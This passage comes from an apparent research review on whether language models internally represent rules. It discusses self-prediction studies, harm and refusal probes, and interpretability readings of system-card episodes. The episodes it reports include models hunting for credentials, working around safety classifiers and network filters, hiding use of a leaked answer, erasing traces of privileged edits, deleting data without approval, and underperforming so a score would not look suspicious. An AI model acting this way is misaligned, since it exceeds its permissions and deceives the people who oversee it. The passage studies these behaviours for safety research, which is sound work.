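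The denials grew stronger when the misbehavior was described more explicitly. In the test of cheating for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first predicted that it would choose the overvalued answer 75% of the time. When told that this meant picking a wrong answer to score more points, it lowered its prediction to zero.

A model that says "I would not" may predict its behavior poorly and still state the rule correctly. If it puts its chance of cheating for points at 0%, it may be right that it isn't supposed to cheat. The correlations measure whether models can predict their conduct, so a low score doesn't show that they have no representation of what they should do. A model could also break a rule that its activations represent without being able to predict that it would.

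But the denials are not good evidence that a model represents its own rules either. In the test of tool misuse under pressure, every model gave the same denial every time. A model could get that answer from general knowledge of what people expect of AI assistants, and the answer would be correct even if the model's behavior had no connection to the rule.

### Where models differ most

A model can only show self-knowledge about behavior that differs between models. If all models find the same school subjects difficult, a prediction about AI in general will be right about each of them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behavior is specific to that model:

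model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The share was 0.04 for factual knowledge, so there was almost nothing left for self-knowledge to predict on that test. The share was highest, at about 0.97, for one of the two airline evaluations.

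In these evaluations, the model plays a customer service agent with a policy of about 1,300 words and tools that change a database of reservations. A simulated customer asks for something the policy forbids and keeps pushing. The software does not stop the agent from giving in. One evaluation measures how often the agent makes a forbidden change, and the other measures how often it hands the customer to a human agent. The model-specific share was 0.69 for the second evaluation. The first comes closest of all nine evaluations to testing whether a model knows when it will keep to a boundary, because the boundary is written into the prompt and models differ in when they cross it.

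The models predicted themselves poorly here. From a description alone, their predictions had correlations of +0.01 with forbidden changes and +0.08 with handovers. With the exact opening of each task, the correlations were +0.11 and +0.22. Asking the same question about AI agents in general gave lower correlations, −0.09 and +0.02, as we would expect if models knew themselves. However, the other models' predictions about themselves gave +0.24 and +0.21, which is as good or better. Each correlation rests on only seven tasks per model, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

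Blandfort and Pawar caution against drawing strong conclusions from the weak results on agentic tasks. The model is shown only the start of a task, and whether it breaks the policy may depend on many later turns with the customer. Even a model with accurate knowledge of its own tendencies might fail to forecast a long conversation. They treat the five evaluations without long interactions as clearer evidence, where the model is given everything that defines the condition.

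### How both sets of results could be right

The studies with implanted habits and the study of ordinary models measured different things. Bozoukov and colleagues asked about one strong habit that applies in nearly every situation, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how behavior varies between conditions. A model that always took the risky option, and correctly said so, would score zero on Blandfort and Pawar's main measure because its predictions would never vary. Their results therefore don't contradict the finding that models can report a uniform tendency.

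General knowledge about AI assistants also can't explain the reports of implanted habits, though it could explain ordinary self-reports. A typical assistant doesn't try to write insecure code, so a model that relied on that knowledge would describe its code as secure.

If fine-tuning pushes all activations toward the concept of risk, the model might say "risk" in answer to many questions, including questions about someone else's preferences. Its answer about itself would then be right only because the question was about the model. The example questions that Bozoukov and colleagues list are all about the model itself. Asking the same fine-tuned model whether a typical AI assistant, or a stranger, prefers risk to safety would separate this general habit from knowledge of its own preferences.

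Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning experiments suggest that their results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, because learning to predict answers to single prompts does little to help a model predict its general behavior. Like Binder and colleagues, they trained models to predict properties of their answers to single prompts, using four models and 30,000 examples. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6% on kinds of prompt not in its training. Its predictions about its general behavior in the evaluations hardly improved, with a correlation with its actual behavior of +0.18 before training and +0.19 after. The other three models showed the same pattern.

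They also trained models to predict how often they would answer "yes" to whole families of questions. The models learned to do this, but the training changed the behavior they were supposed to predict, so some of what they learned described their earlier behavior. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to the other evaluations.

They hypothesize that a model's answer to a prompt is already forming in its activations while it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect this information to a report. How often a model does something across many situations isn't in the activations for any one prompt. It exists only in how the weights respond to each situation, and training can at best teach the model a fact about it.

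A constant vector would be an exception, because it is present in every activation, including those the model computes while answering a question about itself. This could explain why, without further training, models can describe a uniform implanted habit but not one that depends on a trigger. If the trigger is absent when the experimenter asks about the habit, the activations may contain little sign of it.

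Most boundaries would be on the harder side of this division. Zhao and colleagues found harm and refusal signals that appear in response to a particular request. When a user asks a model in general terms what it declines to do, there is no such request to trigger them, and the model may have to rely on what it has learned about AI assistants. If the user instead shows it a specific request and asks whether it would decline, the model could in principle use the same signals that produce the refusal. A refusal should also be easier to simulate than a movie review, because it usually shows in the first few words of an answer.

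None of the five studies tested predictions of refusal in this way. A convincing test would need requests that some models decline and others accept, because general knowledge of AI assistants would be enough to predict the response to any other request. It would also need the comparisons with other models and with the generic question. Blandfort and Pawar propose a complementary test on open models, in which a probe is trained to predict how often a model shows a behavior from its activations while it answers questions about that behavior. If the probe succeeded where the model's own answer failed, the model would have the information but be unable to state it.

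## The view that models represent a rule even while breaking it

Most of the evidence so far concerns requests, which a model either answers or declines. But many assistants now also act as agents that edit files, run programs and search databases, often with instructions about what to leave alone. When an agent breaks one of those instructions, researchers can look for a signal of the rule inside the model. Such a signal can't simply be the decision to decline, because the model did not decline.

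Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model in April, analyzes such moments in detail. Anthropic was studying its own model, and outside researchers can't repeat the analysis without access to the model's weights. The experimenters also worked on earlier versions of the model, and they caution that the final version may behave differently. They believe that overly aggressive actions are much rarer and less severe in the final version, and they haven't observed it covering up a violation.

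### The tools and the central finding

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, and an activation verbalizer on an earlier version of the model. Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if it recurs in the verbalizer's descriptions, especially across several tokens. The researchers also computed vectors for emotions from stories about characters who feel them, and vectors for personality traits from activations when prompts told the model to act with different personalities. They could steer the model with any of these vectors, or with the direction of a single sparse autoencoder feature.

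Some of the transcripts came from an automated search through Mythos Preview's post-training. The search flagged a transcript if a feature for a concept such as deception or unsafe behavior activated in the 99th percentile of a reference set. A model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the pipeline discarded groups in which Mythos Preview was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Strong activation alone therefore doesn't show that the model broke a rule, and someone has to read the transcript to find out what it was doing.

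In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete files, but a bug in the training environment meant it had no tool for this. It emptied the files instead, and while it was considering this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated. The solution was valid, and nobody had told the model not to empty files. Anthropic describes the missing tool as an implied restriction, and worries that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as wrong to ignore. If the label is accurate, the model inferred a boundary that its developers never meant to set.

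The main finding is that when Mythos Preview took an action that was unsafe or against the rules, features indicating some awareness of this were often active, and the verbalizer's descriptions also indicated it. "Awareness" here means a state in the activations. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened, or how often the same features activate when the model takes similar but permitted actions, so the finding rests mostly on individual episodes.

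### Looking for credentials

A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a digitally signed change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user replied that it had managed to sign before. The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory.

A feature related to security risks and data leaks activated when the model began to inspect other programs, and grew stronger as the search escalated. Another, for unsafe or risky code, peaked when the model suggested the most intrusive step. The verbalizer's descriptions included the words "longshot" and "risky". The model seems to have represented its actions as dangerous, but Anthropic says neither tool gives clear evidence that the model knew they were explicitly wrong. The company mentions no instruction against looking for credentials, so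 there may have been no stated rule to represent. This episode gives evidence for only one of the four things that could count as a represented boundary, a judgment that something is risky.

Other features may explain why the model continued. After each error, features for persisting after failure, changing approach and using a fallback method activated. A feature that responds to phrases like "jackpot" activated more strongly as the model made progress. The researchers speculate that the drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

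### Getting around a safety check

In the second episode, a separate safety classifier blocked the model when it tried to write a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate. A "policy violation" feature activated both when the model first tried to include the setting and when it acknowledged the block. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model genuinely recognized the action as disallowed.

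The model then planned to work around the block by leaving the setting out of the script and writing the script so that the user could add it at launch. While the model wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation activated, although the text mentioned none of these. The secrecy and evasion features are informative because the model could not have been copying them from its own words. But the block was earlier in the transcript, and attention could have carried information about it forward.

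The verbalizer's descriptions don't suggest that the model saw the workaround as wrong. They present the setting as a legitimate requirement of the task and leaving it to the user as "the right call". Anthropic reconciles the two kinds of evidence by saying that the features track the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong. A person can similarly know that a form needs a manager's signature but believe that a colleague's will do. On this reading, the model represented the rule but interpreted its limits in a convenient way. After the classifier also blocked the workaround, the model stopped and wrote a script without the setting.

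### Seeing a forbidden answer

In the third episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. Instead of disclosing this, the model submitted the leaked number as its own estimate and widened the uncertainty range around it, reasoning in its visible text that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

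No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests the search was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and having privileged information activated strongly. A "point of no return" feature activated when the model noted that it now had the data. When it reasoned that the leak was unintentional, features for rationalizing theft and "just following orders" were active, and Anthropic suggests the model treated its explanation as something of an excuse. Features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active while it widened the range.

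Of the three episodes, this one is the best evidence on whether the model represents a rule, because the instruction was explicit and the signals changed within one transcript. The forbidden records were relevant throughout, so if the features responded only to the topic of forbidden data, they should have been active earlier. Instead, they became active when the model had information it wasn't supposed to have. The later steps are weaker evidence. By the time the model widened the range, it was reasoning openly about how its answer would look, so a feature for avoiding suspicion adds little to what is already clear from the text.

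Anthropic found a similar cover-up in another session. The model couldn't edit some files, so it made the change using privileges it wasn't supposed to have and designed the workaround to erase itself afterwards. It gave the technically plausible reason that this would keep later comparisons between files clean. The verbalizer's output for this step was "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for strategic manipulation activated. The researchers conclude that in both sessions the model represented its action as a violation while taking it, and then hid it. The forbidden programming shortcut that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe fits the same pattern.

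These cases were rare. A model can also recognize an unfair method and reject it, as some transcripts from the same system card show. Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for signs that the model was holding back, and researchers reviewed the 20 most suspicious by hand. In four of these, the model found a way to cheat, decided against it on ethical grounds and submitted a worse answer. In two, it deliberated in the same way but cheated. In another, it had several unfair answers and submitted one less accurate than the best because a near-perfect score would "look suspicious". This evidence comes from the model's visible reasoning, not its activations, but it suggests a model that recognizes a rule may or may not follow it.

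### Amplifying and suppressing the "unsafe" feature

To test whether the features affect behavior, Anthropic steered the model along the "unsafe and risky code" feature in the episode about credentials, generating many continuations of the transcript at different steering strengths. The researchers used a language model to judge how often the search for credentials continued, and also measured how often the steered model refused.

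Both amplifying and suppressing the feature reduced the search. This result doesn't fit the view that the feature helps drive the model to unsafe behavior, which predicts that amplifying it would make the search more likely and suppressing it would make the search less likely. It also doesn't fit the view that the feature is purely a warning, which predicts the reverse.

The two interventions worked in different ways. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. When they suppressed it, the model tried to complete the task by ordinary means, without considering a search for credentials. The refusals appeared at steering strengths well below those that made the model's output incoherent, so they don't seem to result from general damage to the model.

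In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, but with stronger amplification it then became less common because the model refused instead. Anthropic describes this result but does not publish the figures.

The researchers' explanation is that such features encode both the content of the action and a negative connotation. At low levels, the feature makes the idea more salient, so the model is more likely to act on it. At high levels, the negative connotation engages what they call a guilt or refusal circuit, which competes with the action and eventually overrides it.

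A toy calculation shows how two roles could produce this curve. Suppose each unit of steering adds 1 to the model's inclination to take the action, but each unit beyond the first also adds 4 to its inclination to refuse. At strength 1, the net change is +1, so the action becomes more likely. At strength 2, it is 2 − 4 = −2, so the action becomes less likely. At strength −1, it is −1, and the action becomes less likely because the model is less likely to generate the idea. If positive steering increased the inclination to refuse from the start, the action would become less likely in both directions, as it did in the credentials episode.

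As evidence for the negative connotation, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all for unpleasant, highly aroused states, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". However, the cosine similarity for these was only 0.13, so any one of them accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The similarity shows that the feature leans negative, but most of what it represents is something else. The researchers also didn't isolate the guilt or refusal circuit, so it remains a hypothesis.

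The steering result is still the strongest evidence in this analysis that the signal affects the model's behavior. When the feature was amplified, the model also justified its refusal by calling the task unsafe, which fits the feature's label. But Arditi and colleagues could make Gemma 7B call yoga dangerous by adding their refusal direction, so a fitting reason isn't decisive. A useful control would be to amplify the feature while the model does harmless work. If the model refused that too, the feature would act more like a general push toward refusal, and if it continued, this would suggest that the feature acts specifically on the model's assessment of risky actions. Anthropic doesn't report such a test.

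Suppressing the feature didn't lead to more violations in the credentials episode, which is some evidence against the claim that a signal is necessary for restraint. But the experiment tested only one feature in one transcript, and the non-monotonic results elsewhere suggest that the balance between the two roles varies with the situation.

### Acting without stopping to think

If a model's activations contain a warning about an action, we need to explain why the model sometimes takes the action anyway. Anthropic studied this in destructive actions such as overwriting another developer's work, deleting files the user hadn't asked the model to delete, or changing a live database when the user had only asked a question about it. The researchers took real transcripts, cut them off just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there many times.

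The model was less likely to take destructive actions if it wrote out its reasoning first, apparently because this made the risks more salient. Steering with vectors for pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", led to less reasoning and more destructive actions. Steering with vectors for unpleasant emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, or for traits like "perfectionist" and "cautious", had the opposite effect. Even without steering, the pleasant emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before similar moments when the model stopped to think.

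The researchers found this surprising. They suggest that the model resembles people in a low mood, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act. If so, pleasant emotion vectors would push the model to act at once, while unpleasant ones would make it stop and consider.

Peiris (2026) reanalyzed the published results, without running new experiments, and offers a rival account in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* On this account, the model represents the type of situation it is in, using features such as how severe the constraints are, how likely monitoring is and whether an action can be reversed. Emotion vectors pick up part of this because people describe situations in emotional terms. This would explain why the emotion "paranoid" and the personality trait "perfectionist" have the same effect, since both could put the model in a situation that calls for care.

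Peiris applies the same idea to the two cover-ups. In the training text, an agent managing a known violation while someone watches usually conceals it, and the model completes the pattern. If so, features for avoiding suspicion could be part of how the model represents a whole situation, learned from descriptions of people hiding things. This account still requires the model to represent the rule, because a known violation is part of what defines the situation. But it would explain why representing a violation can lead to concealment instead of confession or restraint.

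Peiris also points out that Anthropic used different tools on different episodes. For the cover-ups, it reported sparse autoencoder features and verbalizer descriptions but no emotion vectors. For episodes in which the model failed at a task and then cheated, it reported emotion vectors but no features. In the cheating episodes, a "desperation" vector rose while the model was stuck and fell when it found a shortcut, even though unpleasant emotions had made destructive actions less likely. Running the emotion vectors on the cover-ups would show whether the two tools track the same thing. If the vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, emotion vectors could not detect the relevant structure.

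That test would show whether emotion vectors miss something important, but it wouldn't establish the situational account, because almost any results can be redescribed afterward as a change of situation. Peiris similarly complains that proponents of the emotional account can always attribute a new behavior to a different emotion.

### Being watched

The cover-ups also raise the possibility that the model represents the chance of getting caught rather than the rule. Anthropic has some evidence on this from automated audits, in which another model plays a user or sets up a scenario to tempt Mythos Preview into misbehaving. In 7.6% of the turns, either Mythos Preview's text or the verbalizer's descriptions indicated that it took the situation for a test, and in most of these cases only the descriptions did. In transcripts of ordinary internal use, the verbalizer gave such descriptions in only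 seven of about 2,700 turns.

The researchers then computed three vectors by difference in means. One contrasted prompts in which an agent recognizes a test with prompts in which it doesn't. The other two concerned monitoring and behaving differently when unobserved. When the researchers subtracted each vector from the activations of an earlier version of the model, misbehavior in the audits rose moderately, mostly because the model went along with harmful instructions or misuse more often. Deception and attempts to gain power or avoid shutdown changed little. As controls, the researchers used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving.

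Some of the model's restraint therefore seems to depend on an internal representation of being checked, but most of it doesn't. Even with these vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than two earlier Claude models did without any steering. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining restraint comes from a represented rule.

### Before and after post-training

Comparing the base model with the final model should show what post-training adds. Anthropic collected transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the base and final models continue them. A grader then checked each continuation for the original misbehavior.

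Cheating on tasks became more common after post-training, as did overeager actions, in which the model does more than the user wanted. Deception, concealment and destructive actions became modestly less common. Many of these behaviors were already present in the base model.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The transcripts came from an agent that was about to misbehave, and if the text already contained subtle signs of this, the base model may only have been completing the pattern. It is also hard to say how a base model would naturally behave in a long programming session. The base model's high rates are therefore not good evidence that the tendency to break rules comes from pretraining. The increase in cheating and overeagerness is easier to interpret, because the final model misbehaved more on the same transcripts.

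Anthropic tried to trace these changes to particular features and largely failed. The effect of steering with a given feature often changed during post-training, so a rise or fall in its activation couldn't simply be read as strengthening a cause of misbehavior or weakening something that prevented it. The researchers also found no clear correlation between how strongly a feature affected behavior and how much its activation changed. The vectors for rigor did change in an interpretable way. They became more active after post-training, while the emotion vectors stayed mostly the same, which fits the idea that training taught the model to deliberate more.

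A much simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases and commands from a bad behavior, sometimes worked better. In some cases, the researchers found examples that had specifically rewarded something very similar. They suggest that such examples, rather than a general shift inside the model, best explain at least some of the changes.

If a feature's effect depends on the stage of training, a "policy violation" feature that leads to caution in one version of a model might have a different effect in another. The base model could also already carry information about violations, as it could about harm. Readable signals of a violation are therefore weak evidence that post-training taught the model the rule, unless those signals also change its behavior.

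### Later models from the same developer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports a larger search. During most of post-training, the researchers ran probes for dishonesty, cheating and other concerns on every transcript. They then gave a model access to a verbalizer and had it search the most worrying transcripts for cases where the activations didn't match the stated reasoning.

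In one of these, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter rejected its attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would check whether the network could be reached, then disguised the address so that the filter would not recognize it. The verbalizer described this step as a deliberate trick to bypass the filter. Unlike in the cover-up of the leaked answer in Mythos Preview, the model's visible reasoning gave an innocent account of the action. The verbalizer's description therefore added the intent to bypass the filter, although a careful reader could have inferred it from the disguised address.

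In another case, the model had to write code in a project whose history contained the finished solution, and no explicit rule forbade looking at it. The model copied from the solution, described its choice as ordinary good engineering and didn't mention the source in its report. According to the verbalizer, the model's reasoning had to look like good practice and not just like matching the grader. If that is right, the model represented how a grader would see its conduct rather than a prohibition.

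A third case suggests that a mistaken belief can also contribute to a model breaking an instruction. The user had asked for an exhaustive search, but the model gave up after one attempt, and a probe for instruction violations flagged the transcript. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a nearly exhausted token budget, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left.

Anthropic says it doesn't treat the verbalizer's output as a reliable readout of the model's thoughts. A description alone shows that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, but not that it is reasoning about them or acting on them. The same document's opening summary is less cautious, saying the analyses indicate that the model is aware of transgressing while it does so. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, particularly because the investigating model was told to look for mismatches and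 the document presents only the most notable ones.

In a behavioral test from the same system card, researchers gave models problems whose answers were easy to find by accident and checked whether the models mentioned using a leaked answer. When the instructions said that using leaked information counted as cheating, all the Claude models became less likely to mention having done so, which means the rule affected the models that used leaked answers. Even when the instructions asked models to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of the episodes.

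Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, used much the same method on transcripts from an early version of that model. It repeatedly found that the model represented an action as destructive or beyond the scope of the request while taking it. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. All of these attempts were aimed at completing the user's task.

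The model also sometimes represented approval that the user never gave. In one example, a policy block stopped the model when it tried to delete rows from a company's live database. It considered applying a workaround or handing the operation back to the user, then applied the workaround without asking. Just before it acted, the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the user had already approved the deletion, but the transcript contains no such approval.

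If the description is accurate, the model represented the boundary and the condition for crossing it, but was wrong about whether the condition held. This would be a different failure from knowingly breaking a rule and would need a different remedy, such as training the model to check for approval before acting. But Anthropic says only that the descriptions suggested the model believed it had approval. The verbalizer could have invented the approval as a plausible explanation for the deletion, or the model could have produced it as an excuse after settling on the workaround. One way to test whether it was an excuse would be to add a message in which the user explicitly refuses permission. A model that was mistaken about the approval should then stop, while one that was making excuses might go ahead and produce another.

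## Whether the signals stand for the rule or for something correlated with it

A feature labelled "policy violation" might activate because the model represents a rule and detects that an action breaks it. It might also activate because the transcript is full of blocked commands and permission errors, which often appear near talk of violations in the text that models learn from. The harmfulness and refusal directions raise the same doubt, and the five readings of the evidence first part ways here. A signal could carry at least four different contents:

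- dangerous-sounding words or a dangerous topic;
- harm, as pretraining text describes it;
- the style of the coming reply, such as an apology;
- the rule that training or the prompt has set.

Researchers often can't distinguish these using a model's answers alone. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares Minerva-7B's answers on 124 pairs of requests, each made up of a risky request and a control. The model complied with both requests in 59 pairs and refused both out of caution in another 20. For those 79 pairs, a reader can't tell from the answers whether the model had registered the risk. Researchers therefore need cases where signals with the four contents would differ, and the table shows when each signal should be active.

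| Test | Words or topic | Harm | Reply style | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request that sounds dangerous | Yes | No | Only if the model declines | No |
| Harmless request that a rule forbids | No | No | Only if the model declines | Yes |
| Same harmless request, now permitted by the prompt | No | No | Only if the model declines | No |
| Harmful request to a base model | Yes | Yes | Only if the model declines | Only if pretraining text taught the rule |
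| Harmful, forbidden request in an unfamiliar domain | Only if the words are familiar | Yes | Only if the model declines | Yes |

A real signal may mix several contents, and its results would then fall between the columns.

### Dangerous words and topics

Probes that detect malicious requests can fail on requests from unfamiliar datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes scored above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets, but many failed on other datasets. A probe for Llama 3.1 70B that had scored 99.4% in the first test recognized only 0.5% of the malicious prompts in one new dataset and 0.4% in another. It also classified 94.6% of new harmless prompts correctly, so it was labeling nearly every unfamiliar prompt as harmless.

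A much simpler classifier that sees only words and short word sequences, not activations, scored 84–100% on the original collections, so a classifier can do well on them without detecting harm. To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognized only 8–37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless, but 83–100% when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing. They labeled as malicious 40–80% of XSTest's harmless requests with words such as "kill".

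Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harm. Their results support this well for the probes but are weaker evidence about the models. A classifier trained on two collections that differ in several ways can use whichever difference is easiest, so the model may still represent harm along some other direction. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that it does. When their models wrongly refused harmless requests, the internal representations of those requests at the end of the instruction still mostly grouped with those of other harmless requests.

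A harder test compares harmful requests with legitimate requests on the same topic. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built 450 such pairs. One request might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analyzing it during an authorized investigation. Schwarz computed a difference-in-means direction in each of five open models from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the pairs. On the main set of 70 pairs, the AUROC fell from at least 99.6% to between 70.1% and 86.0%.

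Within a pair, the harmful request still usually scored higher (83–93% of the time), but this doesn't give a usable boundary. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 5 and 4 in a pair about malware, and 3 and 2 in a pair about locks. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about locks also blocks the legitimate request about malware. At the thresholds Schwarz carried over, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocked 69–99% of the legitimate ones.

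On XSTest, these probes rarely blocked harmless requests, doing better than those of Wang and colleagues. So they weren't just reacting to words like "kill", and seem to have tracked something closer to a topic that often involves harm. In the three models where Schwarz trained new probes directly on matched pairs, the probes could tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. The activations contained the distinction, but the direction from the broad comparison mostly missed it. Two of his five models were community variants with altered refusal behavior, so the results are less representative of ordinary assistants.

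### Rules that have nothing to do with harm

If a signal stands for a rule, it should change when the rule changes. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on detectors that check text against written rules. These included guard models, which are separate classifiers like Llama Guard, and a difference-in-means probe. The probe was computed from ten pairs of compliant and violating texts and tested mainly on Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters.

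Suppose a rule requires companies to delete personal data within 90 days, and a company keeps some for 400 days. A detector should flag this. But the detectors also flagged such cases when the experimenters removed the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one, and their accuracy stayed the same. Some of the detectors are guards that never receive the rule, so changing it couldn't affect them. One guard does read the rule and correctly identified the relevant clause 91–95% of the time, but it barely changed its verdict when the experimenters swapped that clause for a permissive one.

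Sadhu and colleagues then built a benchmark that crosses two rules with two scenarios, so that neither predicts the verdict alone. Here is a simplified version:

| | Company deletes data after 60 days | Company deletes data after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | Allowed | Violation |
| Rule: keep for at least 90 days | Violation | Allowed |

To get all four cases right, a detector has to score the scenario in light of the rule. Adding separate scores for the rule and the scenario can't work, because 400 days must score higher than 60 days under the first rule and lower under the second. Every fast detector, including the probe, failed the benchmark, while a model that reasoned step by step passed.

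The failure suggests that a general "violation" direction mostly reflects what violations look like, such as long delays and leaked records. It doesn't show that the model has no representation of the rule. The direction was computed from cases where the scenario alone usually shows whether the rule was broken, so it could separate them without depending on the rule. The success of step-by-step reasoning also suggests that a model may work out whether a rule applies while it writes. If so, a measurement taken before it starts writing would miss the result.

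*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence on permissions. When the query stayed the same but its permissions changed, activations in the middle-to-late layers shifted reproducibly and formed distinguishable clusters. A signal for harm or topic in the query shouldn't shift like this. But activations also carry information about earlier text, and different permissions come with different words, so the clusters could reflect the permission text even if the model hasn't worked out whether the query is allowed.

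The refusal direction is a poor general signal for "forbidden". When Wang, Miehling and colleagues told models to refuse every request, the directions for safety refusals didn't fully account for the resulting refusals, as they should have if they stood for prohibition of any kind.

### What base models already carry

Arditi and colleagues had already found traces of the refusal direction in base models. These traces can't reflect a rule taught only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both kinds refused only 3% of harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the chat model's refusal direction from the base model nearly ended its refusals.

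Base models may refuse because their training text contains refusals by chatbots. Commenters on the post pointed out that Qwen2's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, often just a statement that it didn't understand or couldn't help, and removing the refusal direction didn't stop them. Some tendency to decline therefore comes from ordinary text, but the refusal direction's control over refusals, which Arditi and colleagues found in chat models, may depend on examples of assistants refusing.

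Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether a base model's refusal direction still works in the post-trained model. They took refusal directions from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its base model, and another model fine-tuned from the same base. They then removed each direction from the Instruct model as it read harmful requests, or added it as the model read harmless ones.

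| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The finished model | 1% | 100% |
| The other fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, while the other fine-tuned model's direction had a large effect. Two separate rounds of training thus seem to have produced similar controls that the base model lacked. By contrast, when Du and colleagues took a direction that separates true statements from false ones from the base model, it worked about as well in the finished model as that model's own direction. Their method can therefore find a direction that still works after post-training.

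However, this base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its direction could have failed for the same reason as the Bashkir direction in Ivanova's tests. Even so, the results fit those of Reblitz-Richardson, who inferred that post-training builds most of the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B.

A model can be able to refuse selectively before it is trained as an assistant, though. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examines how the opening words of a reply change what an OLMo base model does next. After "I'm sorry", the model refused harmful requests but also harmless ones, such as one about stopping a Python process. After one version of "Okay", it refused about as selectively as the finished assistants and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of unsafe requests. After another version that differed only in punctuation and spacing, it gave harmful answers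 to 42.4%.

A few opening tokens with no bearing on harm determined whether the model declined, which supports the reply-style reading of refusal. But in the selective case the model also had to tell the requests apart, and its reasoning described one as "a serious and illegal question". The base model could therefore both recognize harm and decline requests, and the opening helped determine whether recognizing harm led it to decline. The reply inversion task is better evidence against the reply-style reading of the harmfulness direction, because there the direction produced "Certainly" rather than a refusal.

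Representations of norms more general than harm may depend on post-training. In 2026, a small informal experiment looked for five principles of US constitutional law, such as free expression and due process, in open models of roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters. A language model scored how much each principle drove the decision in each of 49 landmark Supreme Court cases. Simple regressions on activations predicted these scores better than regressions on shuffled scores did in every instruction-tuned model except one Qwen model, but not consistently in the base models.

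With 49 cases and thousands of numbers in each activation, such a regression can easily fit noise. The comparison with shuffled scores reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. The base model's weaker result could also reflect the format of the prompt, since a base model may do little with a question it isn't trained to answer. Steering gave mixed results. Adding a principle's direction made that principle appear in the model's opinion in 11 of 25 cases and become less prominent in 4. Subtracting it made the principle disappear in 5 cases but become more prominent in 7. The experiment is weak evidence that instruction-tuned models carry readable information about legal norms, and it shows little about whether they use that information as a rule.

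### New domains

Sadhu and colleagues also tested whether one direction for violations works in domains it wasn't computed from. They pooled 11 collections about regulation and safety, left one out at a time, and computed the direction from the rest. Its AUROC on the omitted collection averaged 72.8%, compared with 55.7% for random directions. A classifier based only on word frequencies also averaged 72.8%.

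Although the average doesn't show it, the probe scored 78.3% and the word-based classifier 52.3% on a collection of regulatory cases from which the experimenters had removed the stated outcomes, so the activations carried something that word frequencies didn't. But when the experimenters left all the safety collections, or all the regulatory ones, out of training, the probe did about as well as chance on the omitted group. A single representation of "not allowed" should have carried over from safety to regulation, so these results fit better with separate signals for the kinds of wrongdoing in each group. A larger model than Llama 3.2 1B might have a more general signal.

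Some probes fail in new domains because their training and test data were labelled by different standards. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) lists prompts that probes flagged as harmful but the test datasets labelled harmless, such as a request for a love story in which the girl dies. The probes had been trained on a dataset with a stricter standard. Such a probe partly detects the policy of the people who labelled its examples, which may not match the policy the model learned in training.

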